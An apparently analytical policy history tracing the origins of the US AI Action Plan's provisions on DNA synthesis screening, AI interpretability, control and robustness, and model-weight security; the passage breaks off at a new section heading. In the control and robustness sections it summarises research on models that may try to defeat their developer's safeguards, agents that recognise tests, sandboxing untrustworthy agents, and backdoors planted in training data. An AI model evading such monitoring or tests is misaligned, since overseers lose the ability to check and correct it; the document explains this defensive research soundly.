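The AI Action Plan ends with a short section called "Invest in Biosecurity". It recommends making federally funded institutions buy DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, helping those suppliers share data about suspicious customers, and keeping national security evaluations of AI models up to date. President Trump had already required the first of these in an order about dangerous research on viruses, issued on 5 May 2025, eleven weeks before the plan came out. The origin of the data-sharing proposal is much harder to establish.

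### What the three items recommend

The White House argues that AI could give "malicious actors" new ways to make harmful pathogens. Someone who has used an AI model to design a virus still needs physical genetic material, which companies make to order. Two of the three biosecurity items deal with how people get that material.

The screening item would require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use suppliers and synthesis machines with "robust nucleic acid sequence screening and customer verification procedures". The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on "voluntary attestation". Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers screen a sequence by comparing it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the supplier looks into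 the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence.

A customer could divide a dangerous sequence into fragments, buy them from different companies and join them afterwards, which specialists call split ordering. Suppliers normally see only their own orders, and according to Hopkins, they have no way of knowing whether a fragment they sell could be combined with another company's.

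The second item would have OSTP convene government and industry to develop "a mechanism to facilitate data sharing" between suppliers. The White House wants to find "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers", which would include someone who tries a second supplier after the first has refused. It doesn't mention split orders here, but Hopkins reads the item as a response to them, and they were the usual reason for proposing such a system.

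The bullet on national security evaluations appears in both the plan's biosecurity section and its section on frontier models. It doesn't mention biology, and only its position under biosecurity implies that some of the tests should cover biological weapons.

### Screening before Trump's second term

DNA suppliers began screening orders before the government asked them to. Around 2005, scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus using synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a Guardian journalist ordered a small fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), the Center for Health Security's submission to OSTP, mentions both events as reasons for the industry's support for screening. The suppliers' trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), introduced its screening measures in 2009, and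 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued recommendations in 2010, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) by EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology.

The government's advice remained voluntary until President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made it a condition of research funding, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the details on 29 April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework gave funding agencies 180 days to start requiring grant recipients to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its practices. Suppliers could certify their own compliance. OSTP later gave recipients until 26 April 2025 to comply.

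Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 put the framework in doubt. The Center for Health Security, which ran a website to help suppliers and customers comply, was getting many questions about whether the rules still applied. Hopkins and colleagues told OSTP in March that they expected the uncertainty had slowed suppliers' declarations.

### Executive Order 14292

Trump's Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the framework. Agencies that fund life-science research would then have to ensure that recipients bought synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed the new version. Much of this came directly from Biden, and both presidents' orders describe the goal as "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable synthetic nucleic acid procurement screening mechanisms".

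The order's main addition was enforcement. Agencies would put new terms into every life-science grant and contract, and a recipient that broke them could lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Recipients would also have to agree that compliance was "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue an institution for fraud if it falsely claims to have complied. The order directly penalises only buyers, though a supplier that refused to screen would lose federally funded customers.

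The order gave OSTP 180 days to develop a strategy that included screening for research without federal funding, and to propose legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers. The later plan is narrower in scope, covering only institutions that take federal money.

### Why an order about viruses covered DNA suppliers

Executive Order 14292 does not mention AI. It is mostly about gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, and it was meant to end federal funding for dangerous forms of this research in countries such as China. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), says that laboratory incidents probably caused COVID-19 and that Trump has long theorized that the virus leaked from an institute in Wuhan.

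Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert on the NSC staff, guided the order, according to an anonymous source in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump's Broad Ban On Risky Gain-Of-Function Research Nears Completion*. The article calls him head of the White House pandemic office, but Think Global Health says he never took that post and was the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. Parker previously led the board that advises the National Institutes of Health on biosecurity. While drafting the order, he reportedly excluded federal agencies that had supported gain-of-function research.

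The signing date also suggests that the dispute over viruses came first. Biden's policy on such research was due to take effect on 6 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump signed the order that replaced it one day earlier.

Screening would do little to prevent the accidents that worried Trump, since a government-funded laboratory working on a dangerous virus would normally pass a customer check. The fact sheet nevertheless groups the screening framework with the gain-of-function policy, calling both "inadequate policies that rely on self-reporting". Officials who thought scientists had played down the dangers of their own work had little reason to trust suppliers' reports about themselves.

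It is still unclear who suggested including the framework. Parker is an obvious candidate because of his background. But OSTP had written the framework and would have to revise it, so someone there may have wanted to use the order to rescue it.

### The order and the plan's first draft

Dean Ball finished his first draft of the plan in late April or early May, so he probably wrote at least some of it before Trump signed the order. The order was already well advanced by 17 April, when BizPac Review's *Trump's Broad Ban On Risky Gain-Of-Function Research Nears Completion* (2025), a repost of the Daily Caller article, appeared. The anonymous source expected Trump to sign as early as 6 May. OSTP's leaders had probably seen a version of the order while Ball was writing. But the April article does not mention DNA screening, so officials may have added that part later.

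If Ball's first draft included screening, he could have taken the idea from the unsigned order, the 2024 framework or a public comment. The requirement in the final text is easier to explain, because by July the president had already ordered it and Ball didn't have to persuade anyone to include it.

He still had to see that it belonged in a plan about AI, because the order doesn't connect it to AI. Commenters had made that connection, but so had Biden in Executive Order 14110.

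### What the comments on screening asked for

Hopkins and colleagues asked OSTP to "preserve and reaffirm" the existing framework, extend the deadline by a couple of months, and consult the people affected about what guidance they needed. They described suppliers' self-attestation but did not ask OSTP to replace it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, made a similar request. Its *Response to RFI*, by Carter and Teran, urged OSTP to "bolster" the framework and update it every two years. The May order requires a review only every four years.

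The plan's most distinctive language on screening, its rejection of "voluntary attestation", is much closer to Trump's order and fact sheet than to either comment. Both organisations got the screening they wanted, but this is almost no evidence that their comments influenced the plan, because the order would have led to the same result without them.

The comments could have mattered earlier, because they reached OSTP about seven weeks before Trump signed the order, when the framework's future was uncertain. An official who wanted to save the framework could have used them to show that experts and suppliers were waiting for an answer. This is only a possibility, but if it happened, a comment on the AI plan had more effect on an order about viruses than on the plan itself.

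After the order, specialists considered how to enforce it. In June, Mackelprang (2025) compiled EBRC's advice to OSTP in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*. EBRC wanted grant terms to require that purchases come from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their basic sequence screening by 1 January 2026. The plan calls for "enforcement mechanisms" but does not choose one.

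### Who proposed data sharing

In their comments on the plan, neither Hopkins and colleagues nor Carter and Teran proposed that suppliers share data with each other. This is surprising, because their organisations both specialise in biosecurity and the idea fits their other requests.

The nearest earlier official source, the government's National Biodefense Strategy of 2022, is rather general. It recommended systems for identifying and reporting suspicious orders, according to *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a paper on the website of the supplier Twist Bioscience. Under such a system, a supplier could report an order to the authorities without other suppliers learning of it.

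Two proposals from outside government come closer. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), dated July, suggested a federal database or information-sharing platform, including flagged sequences and customer profiles, to catch split orders. After the plan's release, Hopkins described the Center for Health Security's proposal for the revised framework, in which NIST would choose an independent body to run a database of suspicious orders. Suppliers would report to it but could not see one another's customers. She thought Congress would probably have to pay for it.

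Both gave advice on the framework that Trump had told OSTP to revise, not on the AI plan. From May, OSTP's small staff was working on both the framework and the plan. A suggestion for one could easily have ended up in the other, either because Ball saw it or because a colleague added it during revisions. This seems the most likely route for the data-sharing item, although the evidence is incomplete. White House offices received the whole plan around late June, so ARI's July document is probably too late to be the source unless ARI had already made the suggestion in person. Hopkins does not say when the center first made its recommendation.

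The IGSC could also have suggested it, since its members would have to provide the data. They already followed a common screening protocol, but under the system Gammack describes, each company investigates its own customers. No IGSC proposal that closely matches the plan has surfaced.

Fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security, according to IFP's strategy for the DNA supply chain. In such a small field, the idea of data sharing probably came from one of them, or from an official who had read their work. Of the three items, data sharing is therefore the most likely to reflect outside influence. But the plan's wording is too brief to identify a particular group, and it omits the most distinctive parts of Hopkins's proposal, such as the independent operator and the limits on what suppliers could see.

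### Biological evaluations

Biosecurity groups had detailed ideas about testing AI models. Hopkins and colleagues wanted AISI "or its equivalent" to develop a standard set of biological tests. Because nobody can test for every harmful ability, they proposed starting with those that could lead to mass casualties. Experts at a 2024 meeting the center held had identified seven such abilities, including designing viruses that evade immunity. Carter and Teran asked for research on safeguards for models trained on biological data and for AI agents that work in laboratories.

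The evaluation bullet includes none of these details, only a general instruction to build and maintain tests, which officials could have taken from existing work. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden had already told AISI and two departments to plan classified biological tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce had existed since November of that year.

The Center for Health Security may have had more influence through that existing work. As a member of AISI's consortium, it contributed to work on capability evaluations and red-teaming for biological risks. Hopkins and colleagues say the consortium helped produce an appendix on biological misuse for NIST's draft guidance to developers. If so, the center had helped build part of the programme that it later asked OSTP, in its comment, to keep.

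The plan's section on testing is also vague about which models it covers. It refers to "frontier" models without explaining whether specialised models trained on biological data would count. Hopkins distinguishes these from chatbots, which mainly increase the number of people able to make a known pathogen, whereas some biological models could help design a worse one. The largest biological model at the time, Evo 2, took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train, more than 20 times Biden's reporting threshold for biological models but well below his general threshold of 10²⁶. Hopkins wanted CAISI to offer to test a very small number of biological models. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the security think tank CSIS, likewise recommends that CAISI evaluate the most advanced biological models.

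### Other supporters

Suppliers had a commercial reason to support compulsory screening. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer. Gammack complains that a company that skips it may win the sale, so responsible suppliers benefit when their competitors have to screen too.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum behind screening to this industry support, national security concerns in both parties, and biosecurity incidents. The AI Action Plan's screening item therefore had supporters who cared about viruses, terrorism or fair competition, whether or not they worried about AI.

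The table applies the four kinds of evidence to each item.

| Evidence | Screening | Data sharing | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive detail | Enforcement in place of attestation, as in the May order | Sharing between suppliers, as in advice from ARI and the Center for Health Security | None specific to biology |
| Earlier official source | Executive Orders 14110 and 14292; the 2024 framework | A general recommendation in 2022 | Biden's memorandum; TRAINS |
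| Timing | Order in preparation during the first draft | ARI's proposal later than the first draft; the center's undated | Work under way before the comments |
| Supporters with other motives | Critics of gain-of-function research; suppliers | Possibly suppliers | AI companies |

The comments probably had very little added effect on the screening provision. On evaluations, the groups had more opportunity to influence the earlier programme than the plan's wording. By contrast, the data-sharing provision had no close official source and no obvious powerful sponsor. Without the specialists who worried about split orders, the plan might well have omitted it.

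### What happened to the framework

OSTP missed the August 2025 deadline and had still not revised or replaced the 2024 framework by July 2026, according to Legis1, which cites the Congressional Research Service. Parker had resigned in July 2025, the month the plan came out, and everyone at the separate White House pandemic office had left by the end of June, according to Think Global Health.

The administration finished the order's policy on gain-of-function research first. HHS announced the policy on 28 July 2026 in *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, almost eleven months after the policy's deadline. Institutions that violate it risk losing funding and up to five years of eligibility, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. This sequence fits the motive of the May 2025 order, which treated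 DNA screening as a secondary subject.

The delay made it harder for suppliers to prepare for a stricter standard due on 13 October 2026, which would require them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble a known threat. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

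A new federal DNA screening policy had appeared by November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it a workable system for federally funded science, the part of the market the AI Action Plan had covered.

There is less sign of progress on data sharing. OSTP had probably not set up a working system by July 2026, when Gammack was still warning that AI could help someone divide a dangerous design into harmless-looking parts. GEN's June *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* proposed that suppliers record their orders so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. Such records would help after a suspicious event, but they would not warn a supplier that another company had just sold the missing fragment.

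### Bills in Congress

Rules attached to federal grants do not bind private buyers who take no federal money, so the June letter called for mandatory screening across the United States. Its supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

In January, ARI (2026) summarised a bill that would give the commerce secretary a year to issue binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA or the machines that make them. The companies would have to screen every order, verify every customer and use privacy-preserving methods to detect split orders. ARI presented the bill as a response to the request for legislation in Executive Order 14292. The bill would regulate suppliers directly, whereas the AI Action Plan relied on conditions attached to their customers'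 grants and a voluntary meeting with OSTP.

In September 2026, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was moving through the Senate, and two House members, one from each party, had proposed a narrower one. California was considering its own screening law, which Gammack welcomed while warning that different state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. Congress had still not passed a federal screening law in November, when NTI pointed out that suitable bill text already existed.

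## Where the interpretability, control and robustness provisions came from

President Trump had ordered DNA screening eleven weeks before the plan recommended it. No such order preceded the plan's section on research into how AI models work, titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Safety researchers study these subjects, so their influence ought to be easier to find here than in the DNA provisions, but the section may also have had other sources. Dean Ball had called for interpretability research before he joined OSTP, and the military had a long history with two of the three topics.

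### The three items

The main item is a technology development programme that DARPA, the military's long-range research agency, would lead in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). OSTP would prioritise the three topics in its next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research. Several agencies would also hold a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". None of the items has a budget or deadline.

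The White House introduces the interpretability, control and robustness provisions by admitting that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It says it wants to understand these systems better so that the military can use them.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail. An attacker might alter an image so that a drone mistakes a truck for a bus, or plant files in a model's training data that make it misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. The term covers attacks by outsiders but not trouble a model causes by itself.

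### What the White House meant by "control"

The plan doesn't define control, and its wording varies. DARPA's programme would advance "AI control systems", which an engineer could take to mean software that steers a vehicle. The hackathon provision refers to "use control", a nuclear weapons term for features that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon while allowing authorised use. The Energy Department's laboratories design such features, and the plan names the department as one of the agencies for the hackathon, so the phrase may have come from Energy or Defense during clearance. Someone at OSTP could also have known it.

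Safety researchers often mean something narrower by "control". In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues asked how a developer could safely use a model that might be trying to defeat the developer's safeguards. In one of their methods, a weaker but trusted model checks the stronger model's work and passes the most suspicious parts to a human. The safeguards are supposed to hold even if the developer has failed to give the model the right goals.

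The best evidence of how the government came to understand "control" is DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda for the programme that carries out the plan's main item. It defines control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is close to what many researchers call alignment. But the agenda also includes the narrower meaning. One of its five challenges on control concerns sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do. DARPA wants sandbox designers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operator's.

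Ball's November 2024 essay paired interpretability with alignment, but the plan pairs it with control and uses "alignment" only when discussing Chinese models and Communist Party talking points. "Control" may have been an acceptable name for much of the same research, because it describes something any military commander would want. No public document confirms that Ball made this substitution deliberately.

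DARPA's agenda appeared about ten months after the plan and drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what OSTP meant in July 2025. The companies may have supplied the safety vocabulary. However, DARPA says the agenda also built on guidance in the plan and "conversations with its authors", so at least some of them had a chance to explain what they meant.

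### Earlier government research

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to make machine-learning systems give users understandable reasons for their decisions. DARPA argued that machines would be less useful if they could not explain themselves, and that troops would need explanations to trust and manage them. Several years later, the White House used a similar military argument in the plan to justify interpretability research.

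DARPA had also worked on robustness. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a programme to develop defences against attacks on machine-learning systems. Assured Autonomy, which began in 2017, was meant to find ways to keep checking that vehicles and other machines with learning components were behaving safely. None of the three programmes was about a general-purpose model whose own goals might conflict with its operator's, so of the three topics, control in the narrower sense has the weakest precedent at DARPA.

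Earlier national research plans had also covered these topics. The Obama administration's 2016 plan made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies, and listed explainability, verification, protection against attacks, and long-term safety and "value-alignment" under it. Trump's first administration kept the strategy in its 2019 update. An official who knew these documents could have proposed the same priorities for the next edition without consulting a safety group.

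The hackathon also had a precedent. In August 2023 the Biden White House supported an event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where members of the public tried to make leading chatbots misbehave.

Safety donors had directly influenced one of the agencies, the NSF. In 2023 it opened a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in partnership with the donor Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The NSF may have been a natural partner for DARPA's new programme in 2025, partly because it already had grant recipients working on AI safety, some of them with a safety donor's money. A comparison of the plan with the public comments would not reveal that kind of influence.

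### Proposals from outside government

FAS had proposed a national initiative on explainability in its March comment, with DARPA leading the research and NIST and the NSF taking part. After the plan's release, FAS said that the comment and a more detailed memo offered a "roadmap". The roadmap included shared benchmarks, a repository of techniques, and research with the people who would use the explanations. FAS also wanted agencies to favour interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes work, and to sign agreements with AI companies and interpretability research organisations to test critical systems.

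The plan's three items include none of these details, except that the hackathon loosely resembles the testing agreements. Like the FAS comment, they divide the work between DARPA, the NSF and NIST, but all three were obvious choices.

Commenters other than FAS also asked for defence money. IFP found a group of similar requests in the comments for DARPA and IARPA, its counterpart in the intelligence agencies, to fund work on making AI more robust, reliable, explainable and secure. A separate group of requests was for research on interpretability and explainability to gather evidence about risks. Ball could therefore have seen the idea of a DARPA programme in several comments, so it would be difficult to credit any one organisation.

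These requests group robustness with explainability but do not mention control. ARI later said it had proposed research on both interpretability and control, and it may have suggested the two together outside its formal comment.

The best-known argument for interpretability came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He published *The Urgency of Interpretability* on 24 April 2025, the same day OSTP released the public comments. Amodei argued that researchers were racing to understand AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful, and he set Anthropic the goal of detecting most problems inside a model by 2027. He mainly worried about deception and other dangers that are hard to see from outside. But he also observed that companies can't use AI where mistakes would have serious consequences if they don't understand how it works, which is close to the White House's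 argument about defence.

Ball had recommended interpretability five months before the essay appeared, so the essay does not explain why he cared about it. It could have influenced the end of his first draft, which he finished in late April or early May, and could more easily have influenced the revisions. Ball probably knew of the essay, given how closely he followed AI companies, but he does not seem to have named it as a source.

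Its requests to governments also differed from the plan's. Amodei wanted light-touch rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to give researchers more time, but he did not propose a DARPA programme. Interpretability was not a main priority in Anthropic's March comment either, so the company seems to have put more effort into persuading OSTP about testing and security.

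### How distinctive the wording is

A phrase in the plan could show safety researchers' influence if they had used it earlier and other likely sources had not. The table lists the plan's main phrases and who used them before.

| Wording in the plan | Earlier users | Strength as evidence of safety researchers' influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Interpretability" | AI companies, academics, Ball | Moderate, since DARPA had preferred "explainable" |
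| "Control" beside interpretability | Safety researchers, possibly ARI | Moderate, because the plan does not define it |
| "Adversarial robustness" | Machine-learning researchers, DARPA | Weak |
| "Use control" | Nuclear weapons specialists | None |
| Frontier models are "poorly understood" | Anthropic, many academics | Weak to moderate |

For comparison, DARPA's usual vocabulary appears in its description of CLARA, a programme it launched in February 2026. CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions by formal logic. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that the agency wants "high-assurance" AI, with proofs that people can check and "strong logical explainability". DARPA criticised the common practice of attaching reasoning tools to a large language model, because such systems usually have weak assurance.

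CLARA suggests that when DARPA follows its own traditions, it designs systems from the start to be easier to verify. The plan instead recommends finding out what happens inside the opaque systems companies already sell. That is much closer to the research agenda at Anthropic and in the safety field, so DARPA's traditions alone do not explain the recommendation well.

The plan's admission that frontier systems are poorly understood is weak evidence that it drew on Anthropic's writing. *America's AI Action Plan*, a July 2025 commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, quoted an Anthropic post that makes almost the same point. Anthropic wrote that "it's not clear why the model gave that particular response instead of another", and the White House wrote that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". But by 2025 this was a standard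 way to introduce the subject, and a drafter could have picked it up from dozens of articles. The evidence would be far stronger if the White House had also repeated an unusual claim, such as Amodei's target date.

Ball is a more likely immediate source than any of these organisations. He had used the word interpretability, wanted the government to take the research seriously, and controlled the text. But in his earlier writing he had not put together this particular combination of topics or suggested DARPA for the work. The idea of using DARPA could have come from comments, and the combination could have come from conversations with safety researchers, from the agencies, or from Ball's own reading.

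On the remaining tests, some research on explainability and robustness would probably have gone ahead without safety groups, because it had strong official precedents and the military, universities and AI companies all had their own reasons to welcome the money. It was much less certain that the plan would have a separate section on frontier models with interpretability first in its title. Ball is the person most likely to have got that section included, and safety researchers may deserve part of the credit if they helped form his views.

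### Whether research was simply the cheapest thing to grant

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the section was much of a victory. Paying professors to study AI models places no duty on any company, needs no new law, delays no product and can be funded from an existing research budget. An administration that wanted to please people worried about AI while conceding as little as possible would have chosen something very similar.

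The reactions to the plan give the objection some support. Nonnecke at Americans for Responsible Innovation said it called for "major investment" in the three topics, although the White House had not mentioned a sum. AEI more accurately called the partnership between DARPA, CAISI and the NSF "a start" that "lacks the urgency and scale this issue demands". It wanted a dedicated national effort centred on interpretability, arguing that the government could not safely speed up the use of AI without also speeding up its understanding of AI.

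Funding this research was unlikely to upset any company, which explains why nobody blocked the section better than it explains why anyone wrote it. The same was true of many other research topics, and OSTP was turning down good ideas to keep the plan short. Yet interpretability, control and robustness got three recommendations and a paragraph of explanation, while the neighbouring section on the science of AI has a single recommendation, to invest in research that advances AI's capabilities. This is some evidence that someone involved in the plan cared about these topics, but it doesn't show who.

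The objection does more to weaken claims about the effect of advocacy. If officials had little reason to refuse, a group that asked for the research faced little resistance, and its success is weak evidence that it could have won anything harder. A donor should also ask what the research will achieve, because even an excellent method for detecting deception helps only if developers use it and act on the results, and the plan doesn't require them to do either.

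### From the plan to AI Forge

The research priorities reached agencies' budget guidance within about two months. In late September 2025, a White House (2025) memo listed the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and adversarial robustness among its AI priorities for fiscal year 2027. OSTP's Michael Kratsios and budget director Russell Vought sent the memo to agency heads, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The memo serves part of the purpose the plan had intended for the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, but only for one budget year.

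The government asked for public comments on a new edition of the strategic plan in late April 2025, while Ball was finishing his first draft of the AI Action Plan, which later described the new edition as "forthcoming". OSTP does not appear to have published it. On 20 August 2026, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an AI plan, probably this one.

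DARPA launched its programme under the name AI Forge. AI officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies also took part in the January 2026 workshop, and DARPA published the research agenda that June. The agenda quotes the plan's recommendation word for word in a footnote and uses its three topics as headings, with five challenges under each. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return.

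Much of the agenda would be familiar to a safety researcher. On interpretability, DARPA wants methods that identify which mechanism inside a model caused a decision, since many existing methods show only that some feature was correlated with it. It warns that automated explanations could be fluent but false, leading operators to trust a system too much. On control, it wants tests that still work when an agent has learned to recognise them, and ways to correct or stop a running agent.

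Other parts reflect military needs. DARPA wants AI systems that keep learning from new data in the field, even though an enemy could use that data to corrupt them. It holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make the practice secure. Some safety researchers might have preferred to ask first whether the military should use such systems at all.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice of 1 June, gave universities three weeks to describe their capabilities. It drew nearly 130 responses, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page, which gives no total budget. The programme manager, Matthew Marge, had written in a letter that he expected projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. The letter appears in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Those who reposted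 it there called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that the first round had a lower ceiling of $1.5 million per project, including staff and overheads but excluding computing. Twenty projects would cost at most $30 million before computing. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles applications and contracts. A governing council chooses the winners after shortlisted teams present their ideas.

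By late August 2026, thirteen months after the White House published the plan, the first call had closed but the website still listed no active projects. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of progress up to 27 August, found that the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. The audit does not discuss AI Forge or the hackathon, and it is unclear whether agencies ever held the hackathon.

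In the autumn of 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for the programme's second round in place of the original fifteen. DARPA had added a fourth topic, AI assurance, a term it has traditionally used. Under the control topic, it had added the problem of keeping authority over AI systems that do research and development by themselves. METR had raised a similar concern in its comment to OSTP in March 2025, but the White House left it out of the plan.

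## Where the provisions on securing models and data centres came from

Twelve of the plan's 26 safety provisions concern security in the familiar sense, such as stopping spies from copying a model's weights. DARPA's research may eventually make AI systems harder to deceive, but it won't prevent that kind of theft. The security provisions probably had the widest support of any group. AI companies wanted to protect their most valuable property, agencies already ran programmes for sharing news of cyberattacks, and officials worried about China wanted to stop it from stealing American models.

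### What the provisions say

Eleven of the twelve provisions are in Pillar II, which deals with infrastructure. The other, a short section in Pillar I, would have the Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations" from dangers such as hackers and insider threats (employees or contractors who might steal or sabotage something). The White House does not explain what help the agencies would give. It mentions model weights only in its discussion of open models, whose developers publish them.

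The plan's most specific security item concerns data centres "for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". Because these buildings would hold some of the government's most sensitive data, the White House wants them to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, would write new technical standards with industry's help.

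Dean Ball told Statecraft that the data-centre standards were "not security regulation about private data centers", so a company training a frontier model in its own building could ignore them. He added that the government already had standards for its contractors' data centres and that officials would have to decide whether to revise them or start again. Some people had told him that private data centres might be safer than classified ones, because the government is slow to update its rules and contractors come to treat compliance as a formality.

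Two related items would move more agencies to classified computing and keep adversaries' hardware and software out of the infrastructure that supports AI.

Three more provisions are about warning people of security risks. Homeland Security would set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Many industries already have an ISAC, through which members tell each other about attacks. Homeland Security would also advise companies on weaknesses specific to AI, and agencies would share what they knew about AI vulnerabilities.

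"Secure by design" means engineers build protection into a product from the start. The title of the plan's section on it covers AI technologies in general, but the section's two recommendations deal only with the military's responsible-AI toolkits and an intelligence-community standard. The last three items concern incident response, which means limiting and repairing damage after a system fails or someone attacks it.

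### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), is the standard analysis of how to protect a frontier model. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, assumed that most of the audience had read it.

RAND concentrated on weights because they contain nearly everything a developer has paid for. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that a thief with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words or so, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's basic design.

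RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal an AI model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND also defined five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could resist. A system at level 1 can hold off amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a government that has made the developer a priority target.

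The White House's high-security data centres were meant to resist nearly the same attacker as RAND's level 5. But the White House used neither RAND's levels nor its terms, and security specialists commonly refer to capable nation states, so the similarity doesn't show that it drew on RAND. RAND also considered only what AI companies could do, not what governments could. It could have given officials an idea of how much protection was enough, but it had not proposed a standard for military data centres.

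RAND is also hard to classify as an outside influence, because any idea an official borrowed from it in 2025 might originally have come from another official. Its 32 interviewees included 14 people from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND also thanked Anne Neuberger, who was then President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber matters, and Paul Christiano, who worked at AISI and later CAISI.

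The levels gave advocates a shared target. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, runs a task force named after level 5. IST welcomed the plan's data-centre standards and warned that most frontier developers were unprepared to defend against the most capable foreign governments.

### Biden's conditions for federal land

Six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The idea of using federal land was already circulating. Four weeks earlier, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, had published *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024).

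Companies would have had to meet security conditions at three stages:

1. An applicant would submit a plan for protecting the site, including rules on who could enter and handle materials.
2. The departments would consider security when they chose the winners.
3. The lease would require the company to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which would cover model weights stored at the site.

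NIST and AISI would identify suitable standards in consultation with Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. AISI would also write security guidelines for training and running frontier models. Companies that leased the land would have to sign an agreement with AISI on evaluating the models they developed there.

Trump left Executive Order 14141 in force until 23 July 2025, when he revoked it on the same day he released the AI Action Plan, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. So while Ball was drafting a recommendation that NIST and CAISI help write security standards for AI data centres, they already had presidential instructions to do similar work for a different set of buildings.

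### IFP's bargain

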